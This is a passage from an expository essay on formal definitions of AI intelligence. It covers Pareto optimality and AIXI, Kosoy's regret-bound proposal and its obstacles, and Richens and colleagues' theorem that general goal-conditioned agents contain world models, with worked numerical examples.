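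An agent that always pulls the worse slot machine is therefore Pareto optimal, as is one that does nothing. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but the later result means this is no evidence in AIXI's favour. Hutter had already conceded in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that a convincing notion of optimality was still missing.

### A regret bound as a definition of intelligence

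A regret guarantee can't cover all computable environments either, because some contain traps. Kosoy's proposal to define intelligence by a regret bound therefore needs a narrower class of environments.

The proposal informally defines intelligence as the ability to choose effectively in pursuit of one's goals in an environment one does not fully know. Reinforcement learning without resets is then a natural model, and the reward can be any precisely specified function, not only an external signal. A regret bound guarantees how well an algorithm pursues that reward in an unfamiliar environment. Kosoy also conjectures that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories, and that intelligence is a natural concept because it influences the physical world so strongly.

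Kosoy also assumes, with less confidence, that intelligence has a simple core. People whose brains evolved in prehistoric conditions landed on the Moon, whereas a collection of unrelated tricks, each tuned by trial and error to some problem our ancestors faced, should fail on almost everything else. A critic preferred a middle view, that intelligence consists of many innovations, each slightly useful across a fairly broad range of tasks, just as the human body can handle all sorts of objects without having a simple core. Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core, made up of a spine, jointed limbs and fingers, and that the rest mostly adds efficiency. If we care only about how regret grows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, perhaps only a few innovations matter.

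The Moon landing is good evidence against the "collection of narrow tricks" view, but it gives little reason to prefer either of the other two. A regret bound could still be a useful definition even if the critic is right, because it applies to an algorithm's performance, whatever its design.

One attraction of the proposal is that the choice of prior matters much less if the class is suitable. Suppose some learning algorithm meets Kosoy's requirement on a countable class, so that the share of reward it loses in each environment goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Its average loss then goes to zero under any prior. The Bayes-optimal agent for that prior has the lowest average loss, so its average goes to zero too. By the inequality above, so does its loss in every environment with positive weight. A prior that gives every environment in the class some weight can therefore delay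 this but not prevent it. For example, if the true environment has a weight of 0.001, the average loss must fall below 0.001% before we can be sure that the loss there is below 1%.

The dogmatic prior is not a counterexample, because it works by making the agent expect traps. The class of all computable environments contains those traps, so it does not meet the requirement. Leike and Hutter note a related exception to their negative results. The Bayes-optimal agent eventually behaves optimally in MDPs where it can always get back to any state and its horizon grows without limit.

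The definition would be trivial if the agent's designer could choose the class afterwards. Any single environment forms a learnable class, since its optimal policy has no regret there, so an agent with one stored combination would count as intelligent. We therefore need an independent reason to care about the class, and Kosoy would like one that explains why intelligence works in our world.

Besides traps, Kosoy names obstacles that include slow learning (as in the password game), worlds that match none of the agent's models, and computation. Efficient algorithms with good bounds exist mainly for environments with few states or special structure. A world of only 20 objects, each with 10 possible conditions, has $10^{20}$ states. If traps are allowed, finding the Bayes-optimal policy can be intractable even with a handful of small candidate environments. Kosoy therefore wants to exploit structure,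 such as processes that happen on different scales of time or space.

This might also improve on the kind of guarantee that existing theory provides. Most known bounds allow the agent to repeat its mistakes over many episodes or trips around the environment, but we expect an intelligent agent to get some things right the first time by reasoning from what it already knows.

Finally, the standard model treats the agent as separate from its environment, but in the real world something could damage the agent or rewrite its program. One can treat such an event as a trap, but an agent that must experience it to learn about it will learn too late. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work remained to be done.

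### A fixed policy with many goals

One can also keep the environment the same and vary the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study a policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal may consist of several steps in order, and it may offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

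They call $\delta$ the agent's failure rate if, for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$,

$$P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\pi' \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

If the best possible robot succeeds 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this robot has to succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues describe the failure rate as analogous to regret and call the condition a regret bound. But the failure rate measures the performance of a fixed policy and excludes mistakes made during training, so a robot that made many mistakes while learning can still have a failure rate of zero. The measure is closest to simple regret, except that it is relative to the best possible result and covers many goals.

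Their main theorem is that a low failure rate on deep goals requires knowledge of the environment. From the policy alone, one can estimate the probability $p$ that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For example, we could ask an agent at a slot machine to bring about either "the machine pays at most $k$ times in 100 pulls" or "it pays more than $k$ times", and have it commit to one with its first action. If the machine pays with probability 0.6, a perfect agent prefers the second goal for $k$ up to 59 and the first from 60 onwards, so we can infer the probability from the value of $k$ at which it switches.

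The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. For $p=0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, it is at most 0.071 at depth 1,001. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal at every one-step goal while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

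They conclude that a general agent must have learned a model of its world. But the theorem is about the finished policy, so it would also hold if a builder had worked out the policy from known probabilities and installed it. The theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from each agent's policy. At every depth they tested, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

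The recovered models were nevertheless accurate on average. For each agent, the researchers found the greatest depth at which its average failure rate was at most 4%. The model's average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem, so an agent with four times the depth had about half the error. In this small environment, the average failure rate reflected what the agents knew, although the worst case was the same for all of them.
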